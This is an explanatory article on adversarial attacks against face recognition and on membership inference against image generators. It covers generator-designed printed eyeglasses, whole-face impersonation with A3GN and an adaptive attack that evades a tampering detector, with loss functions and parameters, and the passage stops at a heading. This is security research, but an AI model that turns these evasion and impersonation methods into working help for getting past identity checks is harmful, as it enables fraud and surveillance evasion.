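# Fooling face recognition with generative neural networks, and membership inference against the generators

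## Face recognition, image generators and the two kinds of attack

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of faces in images. Phones use it to unlock, border gates to check travellers against their passports, and police to identify people in photographs. Nearly all current systems use deep neural networks to convert each face into a list of numbers, then compare the lists. Image generators are neural networks that work in the other direction, turning random numbers into a picture, such as one of a face that belongs to no real person.

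A generator can produce an eyeglass pattern, a patch or a whole face that makes a recognition system make a mistake. The generator was trained on photographs of real people, and its behaviour can reveal which photographs were used.

### From photograph to decision

A frame from a surveillance camera contains about two million pixel values. A detector finds the face and marks five points on it: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the five points match fixed positions in a template, and crops it. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a widely used family of recognition networks, uses a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. Its network turns the crop into 512 numbers, called the embedding. The system compares this embedding with one on file to compute a score, and declares a match if the score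 reaches a threshold.

Da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, follows the same reduction stage by stage and objects to it on principle, because institutions end up treating the vector as the authoritative version of the person. The reduction also constrains attackers, because any change they make to the picture has to survive cropping and resampling before it can affect the score.

The 512 numbers are useful because of how the network learns to compute them. Deng and colleagues trained it on labelled photographs (their largest refined set held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people) and gave each person a reference direction in a 512-dimensional space. Training pushes the embedding of a photograph towards its own person's direction and away from everyone else's. Before computing the error, ArcFace widens the angle between the embedding and the correct direction by a fixed margin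 of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. This forces the network to group each person's embeddings more tightly than plain classification would require. After training, the researchers discarded the reference directions and kept the part of the network that computes embeddings. That part also works on people who were never in the training set, so an agency can enrol a new traveller without retraining the network.

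In verification, the system compares the embedding of a new image with that of one stored image, such as a traveller's passport photo. In identification, it compares the new embedding with a whole database, such as a watch list at the entrance to an event. Some attack research instead uses closed-set classification, in which the network always picks a name from a fixed list of people, even for a stranger. An attacker can fool a closed-set classifier by getting any wrong name to score higher than the right one, but to be accepted as somebody else in verification, the attacker needs a match close enough to pass the system's threshold.

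Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) note in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that identification needs a higher threshold than verification for the same protection against false matches. This is because identification makes many comparisons. If two strangers falsely match once in 10,000 comparisons, a search through 10,000 strangers has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9999^10,000) of producing at least one false match, assuming the comparisons are independent.

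### Similarity, thresholds and false matches

The usual score for a pair of embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the dot product (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. Some papers report distances instead. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(a, b), so both measures rank pairs in the same order.

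If embeddings had only three numbers each, the stored one might be a = (1, 2, 2) and the new one b = (2, 1, 2). Both have length 3, because 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The dot product is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the cosine is 8/9, or 0.89, and a system with a threshold of 0.45 declares a match. If an attacker alters the new photograph so that the middle number of b drops from 1 to −1, the length stays at 3, but the dot product falls to 4 and the cosine to 0.44, just below the threshold. The altered photograph would still match in the surveillance platform *City Sentinel* (2026), where the threshold is 0.35.

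Engineers choose the threshold by its error rates. The false match rate is the share of image pairs showing different people whose score reaches the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of image pairs showing the same person whose score falls below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. To calibrate a system, engineers score many image pairs showing different people and pick the threshold that gives the permitted false match rate.

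The rules for the European Union's Entry/Exit System require its central matching service to keep false non-matches under 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%, according to Apila's *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026). US federal guidelines for remote identity checks allow a false match rate of at most 0.01%, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the legal status of age-estimation models. Edakoth and colleagues report that modern algorithms can do far better on good images, with under 1% false non-matches at a false match rate below 0.0001%. All these figures describe accidental errors on ordinary photographs, with nobody trying to cheat.

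Apila's experiment tests face recognition against cheating with morphs. A morph is a blend of two people's photographs, made so that both people can pass with it. Apila calibrated one network, EdgeFace, on two sets of synthetic faces and then tested it on 2,175 morphs of real people. The last column below gives the share of morphs that the system accepted as the person they resembled less.

| Calibration set | Intended false match rate | Cosine threshold | Morphs accepted |
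|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.1% | 0.492 | 73.4% |
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.01% | 0.570 | 40.8% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.1% | 0.640 | 13.6% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.001% | 0.725 | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same network and morphs. Two rows also share an intended false match rate of 0.1%, but their success rates differ by a factor of five because pairs of strangers scored differently in the two calibration sets. An attack success rate therefore means little without the threshold and some evidence that the threshold gives the stated false match rate on the images being tested.

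Attack research has been careless about this. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, examined thirteen published methods that alter photographs to fool face recognition. Most reused the same four thresholds, which date from 2021 and have a nominal false match rate of 1%. But many of the methods were tested on whole, unaligned photographs, for which these thresholds accept 2.3 to 5.4% of pairs of different people. When the team reran AMT-GAN, an impersonation method that transfers generated make-up onto a face, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1% with a threshold suited to the images. A threshold that is too low inflates the success rate of impersonation and makes dodging look harder than it is. Even a true false match rate of 1% is twenty times the EU border figure, so this literature probably overstates how often impersonation would succeed at a border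 gate.

Some agencies have a human reviewer check the algorithm's matches. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of look-alikes that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught some of the errors but did worse on pairs that had passed stricter thresholds.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a neural network err. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition*, state the basic problem as a search for the smallest change to an image that changes the network's answer. Against a system that compares embeddings, the attacker can pursue either of two goals. In a dodging attack, the system should no longer recognise the attacker; in an impersonation attack, it should take the attacker for a chosen other person. Write f for the network,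 x for the attacker's photograph, δ for the change and t for a photograph of the target:

- Dodging: make cos(f(x + δ), f(x)) as small as possible.
- Impersonation: make cos(f(x + δ), f(t)) as large as possible.

Both have a limit on δ. A common limit is that no pixel value may change by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, which keeps the difference faint. An attacker who has to appear in front of a camera can confine the change to one region, such as the frame of a pair of printed eyeglasses, and let the colours there vary freely.

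An altered face can pass for the target and still match the attacker's own file, so successful impersonation does not guarantee successful dodging. On two collections of real photographs, Apila measured an average similarity of 0.015 between different people, which means their embeddings are nearly perpendicular. A vector halfway between two perpendicular ones has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so at a threshold of 0.45 it matches both people, which is how morphs work.

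With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's parameters and compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to help the attack. The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by the same small amount in that direction, in a single step. Later methods take many smaller steps. With black-box access, which is normal for a commercial product, the attacker cannot see the parameters and so cannot compute the gradient directly. The attacker usually builds the adversarial example on a surrogate model, one that the attacker can inspect, and relies on transferability, the degree to which an attack built on one model also fools another. According to Vakhshiteh and colleagues, attacks transfer more easily between networks that share an architecture than between networks with different architectures.

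*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) describes an attack that requires white-box access to the target model only while the attacker trains a generator of adversarial images. The trained generator can then produce new images without using the model again.

Measured transfer rates can depend heavily on how the test prepares the images. Parlayıcı and colleagues built dodging images on three of four networks and tested them on the fourth, repeating this so that each network was the unseen one once. A standard many-step gradient attack succeeded in 54.8% of cases when the test simply shrank the whole photograph to the network's input size. The same files succeeded in only 24.4% of cases under a more realistic pipeline of detection, alignment and cropping. The perturbation was tied to one way of resampling the picture, and a shift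 of half a pixel in the resized image was enough to ruin much of it. When the researchers included the alignment step in the optimisation, success under the realistic pipeline rose to 74.6%. The 24.4% figure therefore reflected a mismatch between how the images were optimised and how they were tested more than any strength of the recognisers, so it offers defenders little reassurance.

### How the generators work

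A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks that train against each other. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). The generator G receives a latent code z, a short vector of random numbers, and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it is a real photograph. Both train on one objective, which D pushes up and G pushes down:

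min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real photographs x in the first term and over random codes z in the second. The first term is highest when D assigns real photographs a probability near 1, and the second is highest when D assigns generated images a probability near 0. G does not affect the first term and can lower the second only by producing images that D rates as real. In practice, training updates the two networks in turn. At the ideal end point, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones, D can do no better than answer one half every time, and the objective equals 2 log ½, about −1.39. Actual networks may not reach this point, because the classical conditions for convergence do not hold for them, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

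After training, nearby latent codes usually give similar faces. A small change to the code can turn the head or age the face while the image stays plausible. Instead of altering pixels, an attacker can therefore adjust the latent code z until the generated face has the desired embedding.

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its training runs the other way, from photograph to noise. The training program takes a real photograph x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

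xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · ε

āₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number t rises. At āₜ = 0.9, the photograph has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32, and the face is grainy but recognisable. At āₜ = 0.01, the weights are 0.1 and 0.995, and hardly anything of the face remains. The network receives the mixture and the step number and predicts ε. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats this many times. Many diffusion models also accept text or another image as a guide. An attacker can instead guide each step towards a target's embedding.

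### Membership inference

Hu, Salcic and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning*, define membership inference as deciding whether an exact record was in a model's training set, given the record and access to the trained model. A record that was in the set is called a member. The attack uses traces that training leaves in the model. For example, a GAN's discriminator is trained to rate the training photographs as real, and LOGAN, an early attack on GANs, exploits this. A diffusion network is trained to remove noise from its training photographs. Whether the set held any photograph of a given person is a separate question, called identity membership. The attacker's access can again be white-box or black-box.

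*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the test as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker has to tell which it is. Most attacks compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, or error, on the record, which tends to be lower for records the model was trained on.

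Average accuracy, the share of correct answers when half the records are members, is a poor measure of a membership inference attack. Suppose an attacker tests a million photographs, 10,000 of which were used to train the generator. One attack flags 60% of members (its true-positive rate) and 40% of non-members (its false-positive rate), so its accuracy is 60%. It flags 6,000 members and 396,000 non-members, so about 1.5% of the photographs it flags are members. A second attack flags 5% of members and 0.01% of non-members. Its accuracy is only 52.5%, but it flags 500 members and 99 non-members, so about 83% of the photographs it flags are members.

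Carlini and colleagues found the first pattern in a real attack. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 small pictures and ran the loss attack against it, which was 60% accurate. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, the ones it rates most likely to be members, the attack was right only 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. The attack was good at recognising non-members, which does not harm anyone's privacy. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low, fixed false-positive rate, and *LeakBoost* (2026) still follows that convention.

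The likelihood ratio attack corrects for some records being easy for any model. The attacker trains many stand-in models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's losses better match the target model's loss on that record. At low false-positive rates, the attack found ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

Even this measure can mislead when non-members closely resemble members. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) reports false-positive rates up to several thousand times higher among such non-members than over the whole dataset. For a face generator, the non-members that resemble a training photograph would presumably include other pictures of the same person, so a positive result may be weak evidence that the particular photograph tested was in the training set.

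## Printed eyeglasses designed by a generator

*Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) showed that eyeglass frames made on an ordinary inkjet printer could fool face recognition networks. Three of its four authors, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer, wore the glasses themselves. The team later trained a generator to design the patterns and compared it with the 2016 attack on the same networks and wearers, so the results show what the generator added.

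### Optimising the colours directly

The 2016 attack assumes white-box access. When it could alter every pixel of the face, all 20 simulated attackers succeeded with an average change of 1.7 per pixel, but only with digital files. Printing and scanning a pattern changed its pixels by 22.9 on average, so the printer's errors would be much larger than the alterations themselves. Sharif and colleagues therefore allowed large changes, but only within eyeglass frames, which people commonly wear. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, or some 3,300 pixels.

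For impersonation, the program searched for the frame colours r that minimise

Σ loss(f(x + r), t) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

The sum runs over a few dozen photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern does not depend on one exact pose. The loss is low when the network f assigns a high probability to the target t. TV, the total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Keeping it low produces smooth patches, which cameras capture more reliably than fine speckle. For each pixel, NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together the distances between that pixel's colour and 30 colours the printer can produce, so a pixel that matches one of those colours scores zero. For dodging, the program instead maximises the loss for the wearer's own identity.

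The search started from frames of a single colour and took at most 300 gradient steps. At each step the program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since real glasses move on the face. A full run took about 4.4 hours on a laptop, and a printed pair cost about $0.22.

Sharif and colleagues tested the prints on two closed-set networks, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Bauer and Bhagavatula dodged both networks in at least 97% of images. Sharif dodged the larger network in every image. Against the smaller one, he failed in every image until he switched to bigger frames that covered 10% of the picture, which worked in 80% of images. He was the only person in the smaller network's training set who wore glasses, and the team suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Impersonation depended heavily on the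 target. Of the six pairings of wearer and target, two succeeded in every image and two in only about 16%. The success rate for the weaker two fell to zero when the team required the network to be confident in its answer.

### Learning what eyeglasses look like

The 2016 team wanted glasses that would not arouse suspicion, but they did not test this on anybody. The smoothness term in their formula only crudely approximated a natural appearance. Two years later, the team trained a neural network to learn that appearance from pictures of real glasses. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, and *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) revised and extended the experiments for a journal.

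The journal version describes the rules that Sharif and colleagues tried first. One program started from a solid colour and adjusted it gradually while holding one or more colour channels fixed. Another evolved symmetric or repeating patterns, although real frames need not be symmetric. These attempts either had limited success at both looking natural and fooling the network, or failed completely. Smoothness terms and limits on how far each pixel could change did better at fooling the network, but people could still tell the results from real designs. A formula has to specify in advance which properties make glasses look ordinary, and the team had no complete list of them.

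To collect examples, Sharif and colleagues ran 430 image searches for eyeglasses, varying the colour, style and brand, and downloaded 26,520 pictures. Many showed cups, vases, company logos or models wearing the glasses. A classifier trained on 250 hand-labelled pictures kept only glasses on a white background, which left 8,340. The team then transferred the colours and texture of each pair onto one fixed frame shape, because varying shapes were hard to align with a face during training. The transfer method is partly random, so they ran it twice per picture and got 16,680 training images.

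They trained a small GAN on these images for 200 passes through the data. It turns a latent code of 25 numbers, each between −1 and 1, into a picture of 64 by 176 pixels. The trained GAN produced realistic frames that were not yet designed to fool face recognition, and every attack started from it.

### The training algorithm

An adversarial generative net (AGN) adds a face recognition network F to the usual generator G and discriminator D. G generates images of eyeglasses, D is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and F receives pictures of the attacker wearing them. F is the network under attack, so its weights stay frozen while G and D train.

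Sharif and colleagues measured success against F with a simple quantity. For dodging, it is the sum of the probabilities that F assigns to everybody else, minus the probability that F assigns to the attacker. Since all the probabilities add up to 1, this equals 1 − 2p, where p is the attacker's probability. It rises from −0.8 to 0.98 as p falls from 0.9 to 0.01. For impersonation, the quantity is 2q − 1, where q is the target's probability. Calling either one Loss_F, the generator minimises

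Σ log(1 − D(G(z))) − κ · Σ Loss_F(x + G(z))

Here x + G(z) means the attacker's photograph with the generated glasses pasted on. The first term is the generator's usual GAN objective, and the second rewards glasses that fool F.

As in an ordinary GAN, D and G train in turn. When it is G's turn, the program first checks whether the generated glasses already fool F, and stops if they do. Otherwise it computes two gradients with respect to the generated picture: d₁, which points towards more realistic glasses, and d₂, which points towards glasses that fool F better. It shortens the longer gradient to the length of the other, combines them as

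d = κ · d₁ + (1 − κ) · d₂

and passes the result back through G to update the generator's weights.

Without the rescaling, the larger gradient would dominate. If d₁ had length 8 and d₂ length 2, the program would shrink d₁ to length 2 before applying the weights. With κ = 0.25, which Sharif and colleagues chose by grid search, realism would then contribute a step of length 0.5 and fooling F a step of length 1.5. κ multiplies the fooling term in the objective but the realism gradient in the algorithm, so a value of 0.25 in the algorithm gives three quarters of the weight to fooling F.

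The team limited training to one pass through the eyeglass images because longer runs produced conspicuous patterns. Unlike the 2016 attack, which produces one set of colours, a trained AGN produces a different pair of glasses for each latent code, so the attacker can generate many and pick the best.

### Printing, head pose and lighting

A printer cannot reproduce every colour a screen can. Sharif and colleagues printed a chart of all 16.8 million screen colours, photographed it, and treated the range of colours in the photograph as printable. They replaced every colour in the training images with the nearest printable one, so the generator learned from printable glasses and its loss function needed no separate printability term.

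To cope with head movement, each attacker wore 3D-printed frames with green dots and moved their head up and down, left and right, and in a circle while the camera took 45 pictures. The dots showed how the frames sat in each picture, so during training the program could tilt and stretch the generated pattern to fit each pose before passing the picture to F.

For the journal version, Sharif and colleagues also modelled lighting. They fitted polynomials that predict how each printed colour looks in brighter or dimmer light, and used them to adjust the glasses' colours before pasting the glasses onto a photograph. Because polynomials are differentiable, the gradient could pass back through them to the generator. Without this model, Sharif's average dodging rate under varying light dropped from 88% to 40%, though with one wearer and four networks the difference was only marginally significant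 (p = 0.06).

### Digital tests

Sharif and colleagues attacked two kinds of network. VGG has about 268 million parameters, while OpenFace, a compact design for phones and similar devices, has under 4 million. The team kept the part of each network that computes embeddings and trained two small classifiers on top of it, one to recognize ten people and one to recognize 143. Both sets mixed members of their own research group with celebrities, with about 40 photographs of each person.

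Ordinary frames, generated by the non-adversarial GAN, made the first 143-person VGG classifier misidentify the wearer 27% of the time. The team retrained all four classifiers on photographs with generated frames pasted on. This cut that classifier's error rate to 5%, but ordinary frames still caused errors in 14% of attempts on the smaller OpenFace classifier and 22% on the larger one.

In the digital tests, dodging counted as a success only if the face recognition network picked the wrong person and gave the attacker a probability below 0.01. Impersonation required a probability above 0.92 for a randomly chosen target. Every dodging attempt with an AGN succeeded. Impersonation succeeded every time on the ten-person networks, in 88% of attempts on the larger VGG network, and in 90% on the larger OpenFace network.

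On these measures the generator hardly improved on direct optimisation. Sharif and colleagues reran the 2016 attack without its smoothness and printability terms, and it also dodged recognition every time. Its impersonation rates on the larger networks were 98% for VGG and 88% for OpenFace. A standard gradient attack that could change each colour value by at most 12% of its range had impersonation rates of only 3% to 13%. An attack confined to the frames evidently needs strong colours, and it is harder to find strong colours that also print well and look like normal glasses.

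### Tests with three wearers

Sharif, Bauer and Bhagavatula each tried to dodge all four networks and to impersonate somebody on each, for a total of twelve attacks of each kind. For every attack, Sharif and colleagues generated 48 pairs of glasses, printed the pair that worked best digitally and filmed the wearer in a windowless room. The wearer stood at a fixed distance, kept a neutral expression and moved their head. Sharif and colleagues then ran about 75 frames from each video through the network. Dodging succeeded in 97% of frames on average, compared with 67% for the 2016 attack.

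For impersonation, the journal version gives the average as 68% in one place and 70% in others, compared with 31% for the 2016 attack. Its table averages 67.6%. The 2018 table has higher rates for two of the twelve attacks and averages just under 70%, so the 70% is probably left over from the earlier version.

The journal version's results differ considerably by wearer. Each rate below is an average over the four networks, and an impersonation is "confident" if the target's probability passed the network's threshold.

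| Wearer | Dodging, AGN | Dodging, 2016 attack | Impersonation, AGN | Impersonation, 2016 attack | Confident impersonation, AGN | Targets tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | 94.8% | 9.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 6 |
| Bauer | 98.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% | 49.5% | 20.0% | 10 |
| Bhagavatula | 99.0% | 95.3% | 63.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 6 |
| All | 97.4% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 30.7% | 37.3% | 22 |

Nearly all of the improvement in dodging comes from Sharif. For the other two people, the 2016 attack already worked about 95% of the time. Sharif was also the difficult case in 2016, but the explanation offered then fits less well here, because the new networks were trained on pictures of everybody with glasses pasted on. The advantage in impersonation is more widely shared. Without Sharif it narrows to 67% against 46%, which is still substantial. The team reports that both differences are statistically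 significant (p = 0.03 for dodging and p < 0.01 for impersonation), but the tests treat twelve attacks by three people as twelve separate pairs.

The last column of the table matters even more for the impersonation rate. When an attack failed, usually because the glasses contained extreme colours that would not print properly, the team drew another target at random and tried again. They tried 22 targets to get twelve results, and only four of the twelve attacks worked on the first target. The averages leave out the ten abandoned targets, and counting each of those as 0% lowers the AGN's average from 68% to 37%. The 68% figure is relevant to some break-ins, because an attacker who will settle for any of several identities can also switch targets, but someone who needs to pass as one particular person should expect a rate closer to 37%.

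This selection may also bias the comparison with the 2016 attack. The results list one target per attack, the one on which the AGN succeeded, and give the older method's success rate on that same target. If the team never ran the older method on the ten abandoned targets, the comparison leaves out any cases where it would have succeeded and the AGN failed.

Some of the twelve successes were also weak. Bhagavatula passed as the actor Daniel Radcliffe in 3% of frames, and in four of the twelve attacks no frame reached the network's threshold. How much a low success rate protects a system depends on how the system makes decisions. Sharif and colleagues remarked about their weaker 2016 results that a success rate of one in six may be enough against an access gate that allows unlimited attempts, but not against one that locks after a few.

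Sharif and colleagues separately tested the glasses under a dimmable lamp, with brightness ranging from that of a dim corridor to that of a bright shop, while the wearers held their heads still. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames and impersonation in 61%. The team did not test changes of light and pose together. In their 2018 analysis of head pose, tilting the head up or down increased the attacker's chance of success, roughly doubling it at 12 degrees, while turning the head sideways slightly reduced it.

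### Beating a detector

One possible defence is a second network that checks images for signs of tampering. Sharif and colleagues built one using an existing design that had worked well against faint digital perturbations. It uses the activity in a middle layer of the VGG network to classify the input as normal or adversarial. They trained it on pictures of 170 people, each picture paired with an altered copy that evaded recognition. It made no mistakes on pictures of 20 people who were not in the training set.

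The team then tried an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. They added the detector's error to the generator's objective, so that the glasses had to fool both the face recogniser and the detector. Dodging still succeeded every time, and impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the ten-person network and 90% on the larger one, about the same as without the detector. The detector's perfect score against attacks that ignored it therefore did not predict how well it would do against an attack designed to evade it. The attacker also needed white-box access to the detector, and the team tested this attack only on digital images.

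### Glasses that work for many people

The attacks described so far need a new generator for each wearer. Sharif and colleagues also trained generators on photographs of many people to produce "universal" glasses, which would let people outside the training set dodge recognition. The patterns became conspicuous when the group was large, so the researchers divided the people into clusters of about ten with similar embeddings and trained one generator per cluster.

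Generators trained on 100 people produced a set of ten pairs of glasses that let 92% of the remaining people dodge the larger VGG network and 94% dodge the larger OpenFace network. With only five training subjects and five pairs, more than half could still dodge recognition. A group could therefore share a few pairs without any member supplying a photograph for training.

These figures are upper estimates. A person counted as successful if any of the ten pairs worked, but someone facing a real camera would have to know which pair to wear. The team also chose the ten pairs from a much larger pool by how well they worked on the test photographs, which accounts for part of the success. They did not print universal glasses, because a physical test would have needed too many wearers.

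### Attacks on a network the attacker cannot see

All the results above assume white-box access. To test the attack without it, Sharif and colleagues tried glasses built to dodge one architecture on the other. For comparison, the last column below gives the tested network's error rate with non-adversarial frames.

| Built on | Tested on | Digital dodging | Printed dodging | Ordinary frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
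| VGG, 10 people | OpenFace, 10 people | 63% | 18% | 14% |
| VGG, 143 people | OpenFace, 143 people | 88% | 7% | 22% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | VGG, 10 people | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | VGG, 143 people | 12% | 0% | 5% |

Digital glasses built on VGG transferred well to OpenFace, while those built on OpenFace rarely worked on VGG. Universal glasses transferred 82% of the time from VGG to OpenFace and 26% in the other direction. Printed glasses transferred at rates of only 18% and 7%, no clear improvement on ordinary frames, although the ordinary frames were digital and tested on other photographs. The team had not designed the attack to transfer, so these results do not rule out better black-box glasses. But the 97% dodging rate applies only to an attacker who has the network's parameters.

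An attacker can also design glasses by querying the target system. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues enrolled ten people in a commercial recognition service and used the confidence scores it returned to adjust digital glasses, which they did not print. All four impersonations they tried succeeded, after an average of between 25 and 134 queries.

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked five recognition systems with several methods, including digital versions of the 2016 eyeglasses, in *FACESEC*. When the attacker had to work from a surrogate model, knowing the target's architecture helped considerably more than knowing its training data. This is consistent with the poor transfer between VGG and OpenFace.

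### The user study

Sharif and colleagues recruited 353 people in the United States to judge whether the glasses looked normal. Each participant saw ten real designs and ten attack designs in random order, all in the same frame shape, and labelled each as real or generated by an algorithm.

Participants labelled 60% of the real designs as real, 47% of the AGN designs and 41% of those from the 2016 attack. The generator closed about a third of the gap between the older attack and real glasses. These averages understate what an attacker can do, because an attacker can choose the most convincing designs. The most convincing 10% of the glasses made for physical attacks were labelled real at least 60% of the time, a rate that only half of the real designs reached.

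The glasses looked less realistic when the attack was harder. Designs for digital attacks passed as real 51% of the time, but only 42% when they also had to fool the detector. Having to fool the detector did not lower the attack's success rate. Glasses that let one person dodge recognition digitally passed as real 56% of the time, and universal ones 40%.

The participants saw flat pictures of frames rather than people wearing them, and they knew that some designs were artificial. A guard would see printed paper stuck to plastic frames, from closer up but without being told to look for it. The study shows that the AGN patterns look more natural than the earlier ones, but it cannot show how often someone wearing them would get past a guard.

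### Small closed sets and controlled rooms

The networks in these tests were all closed-set classifiers for 10 or 143 people, whereas a passport gate performs verification. Impersonation was clearly harder with the larger set. For printed glasses, Sharif and colleagues report average success rates of 80% on the ten-person networks and 55% on the 143-person ones. If only confident matches count, the rates fall to 57% and 18%. The team set its thresholds using small test sets, and none of the tests shows how well the glasses would work at a false match rate as low as a border system requires.

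Tong and colleagues found that systems which compare embeddings were more vulnerable than closed-set classifiers under several types of attack, possibly because an impersonator in a verification system has to match only one stored face, without having to outscore every other person on a list. ArcFace tended to be more robust than the other systems tested. The experiments were digital, so printed glasses would probably be less effective against any of the five systems.

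Testing in a controlled room is a limitation that is harder to dismiss. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from cameras, reports that early physical attacks lost much of their effect after realistic image capture unless their designers had modelled the camera's processing. The AGN team modelled printing, pose and lighting, but not distance, motion or video compression. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) adds that ordinary users would struggle to make working copies of such glasses. Near-infrared cameras are another obstacle because they filter out most of the visible colour that the printed patterns depend on. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) reports that attacks designed for visible light transfer poorly to near-infrared face recognition.

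Eyeglass frames also leave little room for a pattern, which Wei and colleagues say is why later researchers moved to larger patches and stickers. Glasses can also be removed, and Sharif and colleagues informed the US Transportation Security Administration of their results and suggested that it have travellers take off glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before being photographed.

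## Generators that alter a whole face to match one target

Eyeglass frames confine an attack to about a fifteenth of the face image. An attacker who can submit an image file, instead of standing in front of a camera, can alter the whole face. Two early generators, A3GN (2018) and AdvFaces (2019), do this. Both are now mainly of historical interest because later attacks transfer better to unseen networks. The gap they left between dodging and impersonation is still instructive.

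### A face recogniser as the third player

Song, Wu and Yang (2018) introduced A3GN in *Attacks on State-of-the-Art Face Recognition using Attentional Adversarial Attack Generative Network*. A3GN redraws a photograph of anybody so that a recognition network matches it to one chosen target. It adds the recognition network to the generator and discriminator of a GAN. The recognition network guides the generator, but its own weights stay frozen, as in the adversarial generative nets of Sharif and colleagues. A3GN compares embeddings instead of class probabilities, which suits it to verification.

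An encoder compresses a photograph t of the target into a latent code z of seven numbers. The generator G₁ takes the attacker's photograph x, with the code added as seven extra channels alongside the three colour channels. It shrinks this input, processes it and enlarges the result to a face of 112 by 112 pixels.

Song and colleagues used seven photographs of the target for training, and each trained model can impersonate only that person. In the journal version, which has the same title, Yang, Song and Wu (2020) tried codes of 3, 5, 7 and 10 numbers and got similar success rates with each. Presumably the generator's weights store most of the target's appearance, so the code adds little.

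The "attentional" in the name refers to two additions. Geometric attention, in the encoder, updates each position using a weighted sum of the features at all positions, whereas an ordinary convolutional layer uses only a small neighbourhood. The encoding of an eye can therefore depend on the shape of the mouth. Channel-wise attention, in the generator, averages each channel over the whole image, feeds the averages to a small network that outputs a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplies the channels by these weights. Song and colleagues added channel-wise attention because they suspected that the requirement to preserve the original photograph was suppressing the target's features.

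The generator trains on three losses:

- The adversarial loss rewards images that the discriminator rates as real. A3GN uses the Wasserstein form, in which the discriminator gives an unbounded score instead of a probability. A penalty with a weight of 10 keeps this score from changing too steeply between similar images.
- The reconstruction loss is ‖x − G₂(G₁(x, z))‖₁, the sum of absolute pixel differences between the original photograph and a copy that a second generator, G₂, recovers from the altered one.
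- The cosine loss is 1 − cos(f(G₁(x, z)), f(t)), where f is the recognition network.

The total is

L = L_adv + 10 · L_rec + 10 · L_cos

For two strangers with a similarity of 0.026, the cosine term adds 9.7 to the total loss. Raising the similarity to 0.559 reduces this to 4.4. The training schedule further favours matching the target, because after every five discriminator updates, the generator gets one update on the total loss and another on the cosine loss alone.

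### White-box results on ArcFace

Song and colleagues trained A3GN against ArcFace and tested it on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 web photographs of 5,749 people. They altered the photographs to match each of five targets and averaged the results. The attack raised the mean similarity to the target from 0.026 to 0.559, and the share of photographs that passed the threshold of 0.45 from zero to 99.6%.

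In that test, the stored photograph was the one the encoder had received. When the stored photograph was a different one of the target, which is more realistic, the mean similarity was 0.546 and 98.9% passed. Without either attention block, the rate in this second test was 93.8%. It was 95.1% with geometric attention alone, 99.0% with channel-wise attention alone, and 98.9% with both. The encoder's geometric block made almost no difference to the success rate once the generator had its channel-wise block.

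The threshold of 0.45 was not lenient, because *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) measured a false match rate of 0.1% for its copy of ArcFace on LFW at a threshold of 0.28. A3GN clearly worked against a network whose parameters the attacker has, at least with digital files.

### How visible the changes are

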